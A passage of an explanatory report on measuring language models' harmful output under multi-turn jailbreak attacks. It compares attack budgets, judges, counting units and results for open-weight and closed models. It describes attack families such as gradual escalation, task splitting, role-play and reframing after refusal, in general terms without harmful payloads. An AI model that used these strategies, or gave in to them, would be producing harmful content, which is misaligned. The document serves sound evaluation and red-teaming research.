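# How often open-weight and frontier language models produce harmful output under multi-turn attack

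## What is a baseline harm rate, and what counts as a multi-turn attack?

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, learn from very large amounts of text to produce text of their own. Developers train these chatbots to refuse some requests, such as a request for help building a weapon. People have found many ways to get around this training, which is called jailbreaking, and one way is to spread the request over a conversation. Researchers measure how often this works by running many attacks against a model and counting the successes. The model's baseline harm rate is the percentage of attacks that succeed when its own training is the only safeguard.

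### How a chat model answers, and why it refuses

Each time a user sends a message, a chat model receives the whole conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. It then generates its next reply one short piece of text at a time. Each piece is usually chosen partly at random, so the same conversation can produce different replies on different runs.

A model's output depends on its parameters, or weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text, including dangerous text. Alignment training then adjusts the same weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the main method, in which developers train the model on demonstrations of good answers and then reward it for outputs that human raters score well. Most developers also use adversarial training, in which they construct attacks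 and train the model to handle them properly. However, developers need specific examples of a failure before they can train against it, and attackers keep finding new failures.

Refusal learned this way is a tendency, not a check against a list of banned topics. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) put 50 undisguised harmful requests to Llama 2-7B-Chat, a small model from 2023. With one reply per request, their judge (the language model Qwen3-30B) found no successes. They then made each request 100 times and had a scoring program pick one reply per request, and the same judge counted half of the requests as successes. Some of the 100 replies were incoherent, and the model is old, but the result fits Nguyen and colleagues' description of safety training as "probabilistic suppression rather than robust exclusion".

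An external safeguard acts around the model without changing its parameters. It may be a filter that screens the user's message, a monitor that holds back a reply, or an instruction that the operator adds to every conversation. Bengio and colleagues also distinguish protections "baked into the model parameters" from those that a deployer runs while the model is in use. They call a model combined with such external parts a system. Most chatbot users are using a system, and its harm rate can be much lower than that of the model alone.

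### Open-weight, closed and frontier models

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Many people call these models "open source", usually wrongly, because most developers don't release the training data and code. People can use a closed model only through its developer's product or programming interface. Bengio and colleagues give Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 as examples of open-weight models, and Anthropic's Claude 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 as examples of closed models.

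Whether a model is open-weight or closed determines who controls its safeguards. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine can leave every filter off, so they get harmful output at the baseline rate, and they can lower the model's resistance further by retraining it. The developer of a closed model can keep its filters on for everyone, so the baseline rate indicates how much harmful output the filters still have to catch.

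A frontier model is one of the most capable at the time of the test, whoever holds the weights. A model can therefore be both open-weight and frontier, whereas "open-weight" and "closed" divide models into separate groups. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document from the safety organization Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, is written specifically for open-weight models whose capabilities in risky domains approach or match the frontier. The gap between open-weight and closed models is now small. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the top four models on one widely used capability index on September 1, 2026 were closed and the next four were open-weight. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier as of December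 3.

### The exchange, turn by turn

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, a framework for comparing multi-turn attacks, write the exchange down formally. Call the harmful request *x*: the thing the attacker wants in the end, whether or not any message states it. At turn *t* the attacker sends a message $q_t$, and the model $M$ replies

$$r_t = M(q_t \mid H_{t-1}),$$

where $H_{t-1}$ is the history, every earlier message together with its reply. The new pair then joins the history,

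$$H_t = H_{t-1} \cup \{(q_t, r_t)\},$$

and the next turn begins. The attacker can send text and read text, and has no view of the weights, the system's hidden instructions or any filter.

A judge $E$, which may be a person, a classifier or another language model, decides whether the attack has worked. It scores either the latest reply, $E(r_t, x)$, or the conversation so far, $E(H_t, x)$, against the harmful request $x$. The choice matters most when the model gives the harmful answer over several replies. If the model supplies most of what the attacker wanted and then refuses the last message, a judge that reads only the last reply will record a refusal.

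The early replies in this scheme need not be harmful. They can set a topic, establish an innocent-looking purpose or supply background, and the aim may become visible only several turns in. Zhang and colleagues argue that the method works because many safety mechanisms are most reliable when a single message states the harmful intent outright, and less reliable when the intent is scattered over a long transcript. *MultiBreak* (2026), a collection of multi-turn test conversations, offers some support. It compared the conversations with single adversarial prompts that a program had generated for the same harmful aims. The conversations succeeded more often, and the gap grew with the number of turns. However, the conversations were sorted by how many turns a successful attack needed, which biases the comparison in their favor.

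### One message, one conversation, many conversations

Suppose a bookshop trains its chat assistant never to reveal how a detective novel ends. A customer who wants the ending has several options.

In a single-turn attack, the customer sends one cleverly worded message and the judge looks at the one reply.

In a multi-turn attack, the customer first chats about the characters, then asks which of them have an alibi, and by the fifth message only needs to ask who is left. The assistant generates each answer from a transcript that includes its earlier answers.

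In a repeated-attempt attack, the customer asks for the ending, gets a refusal, and tries a different wording in a new chat each time until one works. The customer can learn from the failures, but the assistant has no access to the earlier chats because every chat starts with an empty history.

Repetition alone can make an attack much more likely to succeed, even if no single try becomes more effective. If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is $1 - (1 - p)^K$. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a 1% chance per try, which becomes about 60% over 90 tries.

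Published attacks often mix conversation with repetition. In Zhang and colleagues' scheme, the attacking program decides after each reply whether to send the next message, retry the current one with different wording, restart from an earlier point, or stop. A rate labeled "multi-turn" may therefore be partly due to retrying. Such a rate is hard to interpret without the attack budget, which is the number of turns, retries, restarts and queries that the testers allow.

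Attacks can also be scripted or adaptive. A scripted attack follows a script written before the conversation begins. An adaptive attack changes its next step based on the model's replies or the defense around it, much as a human attacker would. A scripted conversation still counts as multi-turn because each turn adds to the conversation history.

### Five families of strategy

Two reports from the security researchers of the network company Cisco sort multi-turn attacks into the same five families. Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, tested eight open-weight models, and Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested 15 closed ones. The families are:

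- Gradual escalation, or "Crescendo": the conversation starts out harmless and moves toward the harmful request in small steps.
- Splitting a task: the attacker asks for harmless-looking parts and puts them together.
- Role-play: the attacker gives the model a character or a scene in which the answer would seem fitting.
- Ambiguity: a vague or misleading context obscures what the request is for.
- Reframing after refusal: the attacker presents a refused request again under another description.

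The attack family affects the success rate much less than the model does. Chang and colleagues used an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, to write and judge the attacks, in conversations that averaged five to ten turns. For any one model, success rates differed by at most 16 percentage points between the most and least effective families. Within any one family, they differed by at least 56 points between the most and least resistant models. Conley and Chang found the same pattern in closed models. Overall rates ranged from 20.04% for gradual escalation to 29.89% for role-play, while the gap between models was at least 79 points in every family. The five families are useful for checking what a test covered, but much less useful for judging which approach is most dangerous.

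### What the percentage counts

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of tries that a judge counts as successful, but "tries" can mean different things. In an invented test with four harmful requests, A to D, the testers hold two conversations about each request. They send five messages in each conversation, and a judge marks all 40 replies. The table shows the turns at which the judge found a harmful reply.

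| Harmful request | First conversation | Second conversation |
|---|---|---|
| A | turns 4 and 5 | turn 5 |
| B | turn 5 | none |
| C | none | none |
| D | none | turn 3 |

The same 40 replies give four different harm rates, depending on what is counted. Five of the replies are harmful, a rate of 12.5% per message. Four of the eight conversations contain a harmful reply, a rate of 50% per conversation. Three of the four requests got a harmful answer in at least one conversation, a rate of 75% per request. Testers who judge only the last reply of each conversation would report 37.5%, because in the second conversation about D the model gave a harmful reply at turn 3 and refused afterwards.

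Published studies differ in this way. Nguyen and colleagues define ASR per request. With up to *K* replies to each of *n* requests, a request counts as a success if any of its replies passes the judge, and the ASR is the number of successes divided by *n*. Zhang and colleagues likewise count how many of 159 harmful behaviors an attack obtains. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call the term misleading because ASRs reflect the share of attack goals met, not the share of attacks that succeed. That is true of much of the research on jailbreaking, but not all of it. Chang and colleagues count conversations in which the attacker achieved the aim. Conley and Chang count attacks, of which there were 6,986 in 1,456 conversations. At about 4.8 attacks per conversation, their unit seems closer to a single exchange. Both reports come from the same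 company and use the same five families, but subtracting one's percentages from the other's would not show how much safer closed models are.

A few papers report several units side by side. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026), which presents a training method for models that handle images as well as text, reports how many dialogues had any unsafe turn, how many passed every turn, how many failed the final turn, and how many stayed safe through turn 8. Reporting all of these takes little extra work once a judge has marked every reply, and would remove much of the confusion over units.

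The measured rate also depends on which requests are tested. Chouldechova and colleagues reread the prompts in an earlier, widely cited evaluation that reported success rates above 80% for "political activities" on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for one of the ten prompts in that category, while seven were borderline and two were plainly harmless. Testers also tend to pick hard cases deliberately, and Conley and Chang warn that their rates describe a curated set of prompts and do not estimate how often harm occurs in ordinary use.

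### The baseline harm rate

The baseline harm rate is a model's attack success rate (ASR) when it has no external safeguards. Chouldechova and colleagues, among others, instead use "baseline" for the share of harmful requests that succeed when the tester asks once, with no attack. A model can score close to zero on that measure and still have a high baseline harm rate under a multi-turn attack.

Testing an open-weight model's baseline is straightforward because testers can run the bare model themselves. Conley and Chang describe their results as "base-model behavior", without the system prompts and content filters of a finished product. But requests to a closed model pass through the provider's servers, and an outside tester cannot always know what else is running there. Zhang and colleagues caution that their own figures for closed models may reflect the provider's safeguards as well as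 the model, naming the safety classifiers around GPT-5 and the prompt filtering around Gemini 3 Pro. If such safeguards were active during a test, the model's true baseline is probably higher than the published rate.

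## How much do the attack budget and the judge decide the result?

A published attack success rate depends on how many tries the attacker got and how strictly the judge marked the replies. Changing either can move the rate by tens of percentage points for the same model. In MT-JailBench, Zhang and colleagues measured these effects by running published attacks under roughly their original conditions and then under one shared set of conditions.

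### Five attacks under common limits

The test used 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests that models should refuse. The four main targets were the closed models GPT-4o and GPT-5 and the open-weight models Llama-3-70B and Llama-3-8B, all of which now have successors. Qwen-2.5-32B wrote the attacker's messages, and GPT-4o judged the replies.

The five attacks use their budgets differently. Crescendo writes each message based on the model's last reply. Chain of Attack and Foot-in-the-Door plan a sequence of messages in advance and revise it when the model resists. ActorBreaker and X-Teaming can also abandon a failed conversation and start again with a different plan.

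Zhang and colleagues count one message and its reply as an interaction. In the original setting, an attack could use up to 50 interactions per request. The limited setting allowed up to 10, with at most three retries per turn and no restarts. Both settings capped a conversation at five turns, so the larger budget allowed more retries and restarts but not longer conversations.

They also varied the judge. At first they used each attack's own judge, except for Crescendo, which used X-Teaming's. Then they counted a success only if three different judges agreed on it. The table shows the results for GPT-5 as percentages of requests.

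| Attack on GPT-5 | Up to 50 interactions, own judge | Up to 10 interactions, own judge | Up to 50 interactions, three judges agree | Up to 10 interactions, three judges agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1 | 45.9 | 20.8 | 11.3 |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 71.1 | 65.4 | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| X-Teaming | 56.6 | 31.8 | 37.7 | 25.2 |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2 | 15.1 | 25.8 | 10.7 |
| Crescendo | 24.1 | 24.8 | 19.0 | 18.3 |

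Chain of Attack looked like the strongest attack on GPT-5, with a success rate of 81.1%. The smaller budget alone cut that to 45.9%, the stricter judging alone to 20.8%, and both together to 11.3%. The smaller budget lowered Foot-in-the-Door's rate only a little, but the stricter judging removed nearly all of it, and the attack fell from second place to last. Crescendo rose from last place to second because its rate barely changed.

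The other three models show much the same pattern. Each cell lists the rate under the original conditions, then the rate with both controls.

| Attack | GPT-4o | Llama-3-70B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 92.5 → 44.7 | 97.5 → 40.3 | 83.7 → 34.6 |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 86.8 → 17.6 | 92.5 → 28.9 | 93.1 → 22.6 |
| X-Teaming | 87.9 → 59.8 | 89.9 → 59.1 | 76.6 → 39.0 |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8 → 19.5 | 59.8 → 17.6 | 52.2 → 18.9 |
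| Crescendo | 74.2 → 67.3 | 72.3 → 63.5 | 61.0 → 45.9 |

The controls also change how the models compare. Under the original conditions, Chain of Attack succeeded almost as often against GPT-5 (81.1%) as against Llama-3-8B (83.7%). With both controls, it succeeded about three times as often against Llama-3-8B as against GPT-5.

The lower figures may not be accurate. Requiring all three judges to agree can only lower a rate, and it discards real successes whenever one judge misses them. All three judges were GPT-4o with different instructions, so they may make the same mistakes. The smaller budget reduced planning as well as the number of messages. For example, X-Teaming got one strategy instead of ten.

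### What judges disagree about

Most judges agree about flat refusals but disagree about replies that give a partial answer, attach a warning, or comply without being useful.

Zhang and colleagues gave their three judges different standards for scoring replies. The Foot-in-the-Door judge marks a reply unsafe if it answers the request in specific detail, even with a warning attached. The Chain of Attack judge is supposed to require a comprehensive answer, but in one of its worked examples, a reply qualifies even though it refuses before offering something on the subject. The third judge scores replies from 1 to 5 and gives a 5 only if the model did exactly what the user asked. Prohibited content that falls short of the request gets a 4.

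A judge designed for one attack may also inflate that attack's results, as Zhang and colleagues suspect. The Foot-in-the-Door attack's success rate was less than half as high under the Chain of Attack judge as under the Foot-in-the-Door judge. A plausible reason is that several of these attacks use the judge's verdicts to decide what to try next, so they may find the judge's mistakes.

Many false alarms come from replies that refuse a request and then say more. In *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that accept audio, people rechecked 500 verdicts by a language-model judge. The judge had missed 3 unsafe replies and wrongly flagged 43 safe ones. All 43 began with a clear refusal and then gave harmless information on the same subject, such as advice on prevention. The judge's verdicts put the rate of unsafe replies among the 500 at 45.2%, compared with 37.2% from the human verdicts.

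Counting useless replies as successes can distort a rate even more. Nguyen and colleagues tested a single-turn attack that relies on translation, using 50 requests on each of three small open-weight models. One judge looked for refusal phrases and counted every reply without one as a success, which gave a rate of 96.0%. A language-model judge that scored how specific and convincing the answers were gave 2.7%. Nguyen and colleagues also read the 50 final replies from Vicuna-7B and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

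One judge can be stricter than another on one attack and more lenient on a different one, so readers can't easily adjust for the choice of judge. In the same study, an attack based on fiction never succeeded according to a third judge, a trained classifier, but had a 37.3% success rate according to the language-model judge. On the translation attack, the classifier's success rate was 62.7%, far higher than the language model's.

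### How often judges are wrong

To find out which of two judges was right more often, *MultiBreak* compared their verdicts with human labels on multi-turn conversations with five target models. The GPT-based judge agreed with people on 91% of the replies from GPT-4.1-mini but on only 13% of those from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small open-weight model, where it missed most of the replies that people considered harmful. The other judge, Llama Guard, agreed with people on 77% of the DeepSeek model's replies but flagged 60% of the harmless ones. With one try per conversation, the attack success rate against the DeepSeek model was 26.6% according to the GPT-based judge and 83.3% according to Llama Guard.

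*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) is the most pessimistic study. It collected 6,642 human labels on four open-weight models' replies to 100 HarmBench requests, sent directly and through four kinds of attack, none of which was a multi-turn conversation. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, four widely used judges did little better than guessing. For example, the HarmBench project's own judge correctly classified 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's replies to direct requests and 58% of Gemma-27B's. On some requests, the judges were nearly unanimous but consistently wrong.

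These judges are probably better in ordinary use than that suggests. The people labeled only replies that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful, which removed the plain refusals that any judge gets right. Newer judges have also done better in other papers. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), the researchers agreed with a judge based on Gemini 2.5 Flash on 91% of 80 replies they had chosen for difficulty. In *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026), a judge based on GPT-5-mini agreed with each of two people on 81% to 82% of 288 replies, while the two people agreed with each other on 76%. No judge can match everyone when people disagree that often, and they disagree partly because nobody has defined harm precisely enough.

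A good judge can be adequate, but one that works well on one model or attack may fail on another. *ShallowDefend* (2026) found only moderate correlations between judges on individual replies, so it reports results under several judges. This reveals disagreement but not errors that all the judges share. The better check is to have people label a sample of the replies used to calculate the rate.

A larger attack budget also gives the judge more chances to flag a harmless reply by mistake, and a single flag is usually enough to count the attack as a success. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found this effect with an attack that makes up to 10,000 tries. In one comparison, the attack had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest after correction for the judge's false alarms.

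### Why a success is not the same as harm

Even a perfect judge measures only whether the model complied with the request. The labelers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted any attempt to help as harmful, even malicious code that would not run or instructions that would fail. That is a reasonable way to test whether a model keeps refusing, but it does not show whether the replies would help anyone do damage.

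An attack success rate doesn't measure whether the information is correct, whether the person is willing and able to use it, or whether it adds to what they could easily find elsewhere, all of which would be necessary for real harm. It also usually gives a mild insult the same weight as help with a weapon. Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting the severity of the content and the likelihood that someone could act on it separately from compliance. They add that a high score "is not evidence of realized harm". A low score doesn't prove safety either, since a few correct answers on the worst subjects could matter more than many on minor ones.

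### Which requests and conversations go into the test

Harmless requests in the test set raise the rate. One widely cited evaluation, whose political prompts Chouldechova and colleagues reread, includes a request for tips on using adult dating apps among its adult-content prompts. The evaluation counts any answer to such a request as a failure, even though answering is appropriate. With no attack, models answered 31% to 52% of the 160 requests overall, and 80% or more in some categories.

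Filtering can also raise the success rate. *MultiBreak* used a program to write multi-turn conversations, tried them on several models, and kept the ones that succeeded often. It then retrained the program on those successes and repeated the process. The final collection has 10,389 conversations. On Llama-3.1-8B, with one try each and Llama Guard as the judge, they succeeded 68.2% of the time. An older collection, CoSafe, succeeded 6.3% of the time on the same model with the same judge.

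The 68.2% comes from conversations that had already worked on some model, so it isn't the chance that a newly written attack will succeed. Selecting for success makes sense if the aim is to find weaknesses, because conversations that fail on every model are of little use for that.

How much more effective one set of conversations looks than another can depend on the judge. On GPT-4.1-mini, Llama Guard gave CoSafe a rate of 1.9% and *MultiBreak* a rate of 74.8%, which makes *MultiBreak* look about forty times as effective. The GPT-4o-mini judge gave rates of 55.2% and 80.4%, which makes it look about 1.5 times as effective.

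### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for meaningfully comparing two rates. The rates must estimate comparable quantities (conceptual coherence), and each rate must measure its quantity accurately (measurement validity).

They illustrate the first condition with a paper that reported success rates of 89% for its own attack and 31% for a rival on Llama 2-13B-Chat. The 89% came from generating 392 replies per request and using a scoring program to pick the best, while the 31% came from generating only one. The gap between the two percentages is therefore weak evidence about which attack is better.

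Testers can also set a stricter standard for success. *The Great Pretender* (2026) varied how many times an attack prompt had to succeed when repeated before it counted. The rate can drop sharply as the requirement rises from one success to ten, because prompts that worked by luck no longer qualify. Papers may report an "attack success rate" under either requirement.

The second condition can fail even when two testers use the same judge. Suppose a judge correctly flags a share TPR of the harmful replies and wrongly flags a share FPR of the harmless ones. If the true success rate is $\alpha$, the judge will on average report

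$$\text{ASR} = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two models that both have a true rate of 50%. The judge is 80% accurate on each, yet it reports 46% for one and 60% for the other. Those figures fit a judge that flags 76% of the first model's harmful replies and 16% of its harmless ones, but 90% and 30% for the second model. The 14-point gap comes entirely from the judge's errors. Testers who know both error rates for each model can solve the equation for $\alpha$ and recover the 50%.

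The choice of judge can reverse the ranking of two models. Chouldechova and colleagues point to published results in which a rule-based judge gave attack success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge based on ChatGPT gave 64% and 36%.

Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a harm rate depends on the attack procedure, the scoring rule, the assumed attacker and the way the testers sampled, as well as on the model. Kaur adds that an attack which succeeds 90% of the time against safe and unsafe models alike can't be used to tell them apart.

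### How much of a difference is chance?

Every rate comes from a limited number of attacks, so it would vary somewhat if the testers ran them again. For $n$ independent attacks and a measured rate $p$, the usual 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

Conley and Chang reported a multi-turn rate of 11.16% for Claude Opus 4.5, in a test that averaged 466 attacks per model. With $n = 466$, the margin of error is about 2.9 points, or a range of roughly 8% to 14%.

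However, those attacks came from far fewer conversations, about 97 per model. Attacks within one conversation share a history and often a subject, so if one succeeds, the others may be more likely to. Statisticians handle this by replacing $n$ with an effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho},$$

where $m$ is the number of attacks per conversation, here about 4.8, and $\rho$ measures how strongly their outcomes go together. If the outcomes are unrelated, $\rho$ is 0 and all 466 attacks count. If all the attacks in a conversation succeed or fail together, $\rho$ is 1 and only the 97 conversations count. The margin then grows to about 6.3 points, for a range from roughly 5% to 17%. A moderate value of 0.3 gives a margin of about 4.2 points.

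This affects which comparisons between models are reliable. The lowest rate in the same report was 7.89%, for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. That is 3.3 points below Claude Opus 4.5's rate, but the margin of error for a difference is about 3.8 points even if every attack is independent. GPT-5.4's rate of 24.68% is 13.5 points above Claude Opus 4.5's, which exceeds even the worst-case margin of about 10.6 points.

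The same arithmetic applies to MT-JailBench, where X-Teaming beat Crescendo on GPT-5 by 25.2% to 18.3% under both controls. That is a difference of 6.9 points, or about 11 requests. If the two results are treated as separate samples of 159, the margin of error for the difference is about 9 points, so this test does not settle which attack is stronger. Chain of Attack's fall from 81.1% to 20.8% is far too large to be due to chance.

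Results can also be grouped by request, because testers often reword or translate one harmful request into many versions. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of multilingual safety training, accounts for this by resampling whole families of related prompts. It draws families at random with replacement, recalculates the rate, and repeats this 2,000 times. The spread of those rates gives the interval without requiring an estimate of $\rho$.

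The simple formula is also unreliable for small samples and for rates near 0% or 100%. If no attack succeeds, it gives a margin of zero, as if the model were certainly safe. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) uses a better method, the Wilson interval, which never goes below 0% or above 100%. For 85 successes in 100 tries, it gives a range from 76.7% to 90.7%, so a rival attack with 84 successes is not meaningfully worse. For Claude Opus 4.5, with 97 independent conversations, it gives about 6% to 19%. For tests with no successes, Kaur calculates that it takes 299 independent prompts to rule out a harm rate of 1% with 95% confidence.

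None of these intervals accounts for errors by the judge. If a judge flags 30% of harmless replies as harmful, a larger test will narrow the interval around the wrong rate.

### What a report must state

Chouldechova and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues both end with recommendations for testers. Together with the points about sampling, they suggest that a usable report should state:

- the exact model version, the date and the settings, including how much randomness the testers allowed in its replies, and any filters or added instructions that were active
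- which requests the testers used, how they chose them, and whether they kept only those that had worked before
- the attack, the model that wrote its messages, and the limits on turns, retries, restarts and total replies
- whether the rate counts replies, conversations or requests, and how many successes each one needs
- the judge's version, instructions and threshold, whether the attack used the same judge as a guide, and how often people disagreed with it for each model and attack
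- the result for the same requests with no attack but the same number of tries
- the raw counts, with an interval that allows for related attacks.

In MT-JailBench, published in May 2026, the Crescendo attack got harmful answers from GPT-5 to 18.3% of 159 HarmBench requests, give or take 6 points. Qwen-2.5-32B wrote the attack messages, with at most five turns and 10 interactions per request and no restarts. Three GPT-4o judges had to agree that an answer was harmful. Shortening this result to "GPT-5 fails 18% of the time" omits those conditions, and even the full description omits how often people would have agreed with the judges.

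## How often do open-weight models give in?

Two studies from late 2025 tested open-weight models with multi-turn attacks. Attack success rates ranged from about 26% to 100%, and they differed widely between the studies even for the two models that both tested. Research from 2026 explains much of this difference by showing that the same model can resist almost every attempt by one attacking program and almost none by another.

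### Cisco's eight models

In Cisco's November 2025 study, Chang and colleagues ran two tests. For the single-turn test, they sent each model 1,024 prompts drawn at random from a private collection, with no follow-up. For the multi-turn test, they chose 96 harmful aims, such as stealing data or spreading misinformation, and pursued each one with the five families of strategy. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which wrote and judged the attacks, adapted each message to the model's last reply. The testers did not know in advance what guardrails, if any, were in place for each model, so some of the rates may not be true baselines.

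The last column of the table divides the multi-turn rate by the single-turn rate.

| Model | Single-turn ASR (%) | Multi-turn ASR (%) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.97 | 92.78 | 4.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.70 | 87.02 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 12.70 | 86.18 | 6.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 18.07 | 79.65 | 4.4 |
| Phi-4 | 6.35 | 54.20 | 8.5 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 7.42 | 48.36 | 6.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 6.35 | 39.66 | 6.2 |
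| Gemma 3 1B | 15.33 | 25.86 | 1.7 |
| Mean | 13.11 | 64.21 | 4.9 |

The study reports that multi-turn attacks worked 2 to 10 times as often as single-turn ones, but its table gives a range of about 1.7 to 8.5. The ratio is also a poor guide to risk, because a low single-turn success rate inflates it. Phi-4, for example, has the highest ratio but only the fifth-highest multi-turn success rate.

The models would rank differently on single-turn results. Gemma 3 1B had the fourth-highest single-turn rate but the lowest multi-turn rate. OpenAI's own tests of its open-weight model GPT-OSS-20b found that it refused 96.0% to 98.2% of jailbreak prompts. Chang and colleagues consider their results close to OpenAI's, which is roughly true of the model's 6.35% single-turn rate but not of its 39.66% multi-turn rate.

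It is unclear how many conversations each rate is based on. The study reports 499 "across all models", which would be about 62 per model, or 12 for each strategy on each model. That is too few to produce the published percentages. For example, Mistral Large 2's rate for the ambiguity strategy is 94.78%, which requires at least 115 attempts, with 109 successes. Either 499 is the number of conversations for each model, which would be close to the 480 combinations of 96 aims and five strategies, or the percentages count something smaller than a conversation, as Cisco's later figures for closed models seem to.

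The margin of error for a rate near 50% is about 4 points with 499 independent conversations per model and about 12 points with 62. Phi-4 and GLM-4.5-Air are too close to rank at either sample size. The gap between Mistral Large 2 and Gemma 3 1B is far too large to be due to chance.

Rewording a refused request was the most effective strategy against Phi-4, GPT-OSS-20b and Gemma 3 1B. It was the least effective against Mistral Large 2, Llama 3.3 and Qwen3-32B, the three models that gave in most often. This may be because the strategy can only be used after a refusal, and those three models refused less often. Most of the differences between strategies are only a few percentage points, though.

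Cisco sells the testing product that the researchers used and the kind of safeguards that they recommend. According to the study's disclaimer, the findings are meant to show, among other things, "the value of professional AI security solutions". This commercial interest is a good reason to check the headline against the table, but it doesn't mean the rates are too high, and an academic study published a month later found higher rates.

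### Ten models under a branching attack

In *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale*, Young (2025) ran a published attack called TEMPEST on ten open-weight models in December 2025. Young tested each model on the same 100 requests from JailbreakBench, another standard collection. The "1,000 harmful behaviors" in the abstract are these 100 requests counted once per model.

TEMPEST opens several conversations at once, has a judge score every reply from 1 to 10, drops the unpromising conversations, and continues the rest. An attack succeeds, and stops, when a reply scores 10. DeepSeek V3.1 wrote the attacks and judged the replies, and was also one of the ten targets.

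GPT-OSS-20b received 8,038 messages, or about 80 per request. This exceeds the 30 that Young's stated limit of six branches of five turns seems to allow, apparently because each conversation could split again and the program could keep 12 going at a time.

In the table, "all queries" includes calls to the attacker, the judge and the target. The last column is that total divided by the number of successes.

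| Model | Requests that succeeded (of 100) | Messages to the model | All queries | Queries per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 100 | 115 | 893 | 9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 100 | 306 | 1,392 | 14 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 99 | 715 | 2,619 | 26 |
| GLM-4.6 | 99 | 2,409 | 7,624 | 77 |
| Kimi K2 | 97 | 1,269 | 4,170 | 43 |
| Cogito 2.1 | 96 | 3,318 | 10,325 | 108 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 78 | 8,038 | 24,456 | 314 |
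| GPT-OSS-120b | 73 | 7,974 | 24,301 | 333 |
| MiniMax M2 | 55 | 4,260 | 13,063 | 238 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 42 | 2,804 | 8,658 | 206 |

Overall, 83.9% of the 1,000 attacks succeeded. Model size did not predict how often attacks succeeded. Attacks on the reasoning version of Kimi K2 succeeded less than half as often as attacks on the standard version.

For the weakest models, this was hardly a multi-turn test. Mistral Large 3 received only 115 messages for 100 requests, so the first message was usually enough. The GPT-OSS models gave harmful answers to about three-quarters of the requests, but each success took over 300 queries. The expense of those extra queries would deter few attackers, since Young estimates that the whole experiment cost about $2,400, or less than $3 per success.

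The type of harm made little difference for the weakest models, which produced harmful content in every category, but it mattered more for the resistant ones. MiniMax M2 produced harmful content for 10% of violence requests and 70% of privacy requests, though each of those categories has only ten requests. Of the 100 requests, 79 succeeded against at least eight models and 19 against all ten. Only three succeeded against five models or fewer, and every request succeeded against at least one.

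JailbreakBench leaves out some of the most sensitive material, including certain terrorist content and highly technical dangerous information. It also counts an answer as harmful if it contains harmful content, regardless of any warnings. In one of Young's examples of a successful attack, Gemma 3 12B wrote a tabloid story about a president's invented drug habit and labeled it as fiction.

Young had a second judge, Llama Guard 3, check a random sample of 500 conversations. The two judges agreed on 78.8% of them, but judges flagging replies at random at the same rates would have agreed on about 54%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was therefore only 0.537. DeepSeek V3.1 alone flagged 74 conversations and Llama Guard alone flagged 32, so the attack success rate on the sample was 8.4 points higher when DeepSeek was the judge. Young argues that this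 difference makes the findings stronger, but a judge that reports too much harm makes them weaker. Nobody checked either judge against human labels.

The 83.9% figure is therefore probably somewhat too high. But the models ran on a cloud service, and Young could not rule out extra safety filters there, which would have lowered the rates.

### Why the studies disagree

Both studies tested GPT-OSS-20b and DeepSeek V3.1. Chang and colleagues measured 39.66% and 79.65%, while Young measured 78% and 99%.

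The larger budget alone could explain the difference, because a few extra tries can make a model that looked fairly resistant look weak. If each conversation succeeded independently at Cisco's rates, three tries would raise the success rate from 39.66% to 78.0% and from 79.65% to 99.2%. The close match must be partly luck, since the studies also used different requests and judges. Real tries also aren't independent, because some requests are harder than others.

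The results also depend on the attacker model. GPT-3.5 Turbo was old by November 2025, and DeepSeek V3.1 is much more capable. A stronger attacker can presumably write more convincing messages and make better use of the target's replies.

The strongest evidence comes from Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *MJ*, who trained small models to carry out multi-turn attacks. In July 2026 they reported results for attackers trained against two targets. The table shows these results alongside the earlier figures for GPT-OSS-20b.

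| Attack on GPT-OSS-20b | Budget | Judge | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco's five strategies, written by GPT-3.5 Turbo (November 2025) | adaptive conversations, 5 to 10 turns on average | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 39.66 |
| TEMPEST, written by DeepSeek V3.1 (December 2025) | branching conversations, up to 5 turns deep | DeepSeek V3.1 | 78 |
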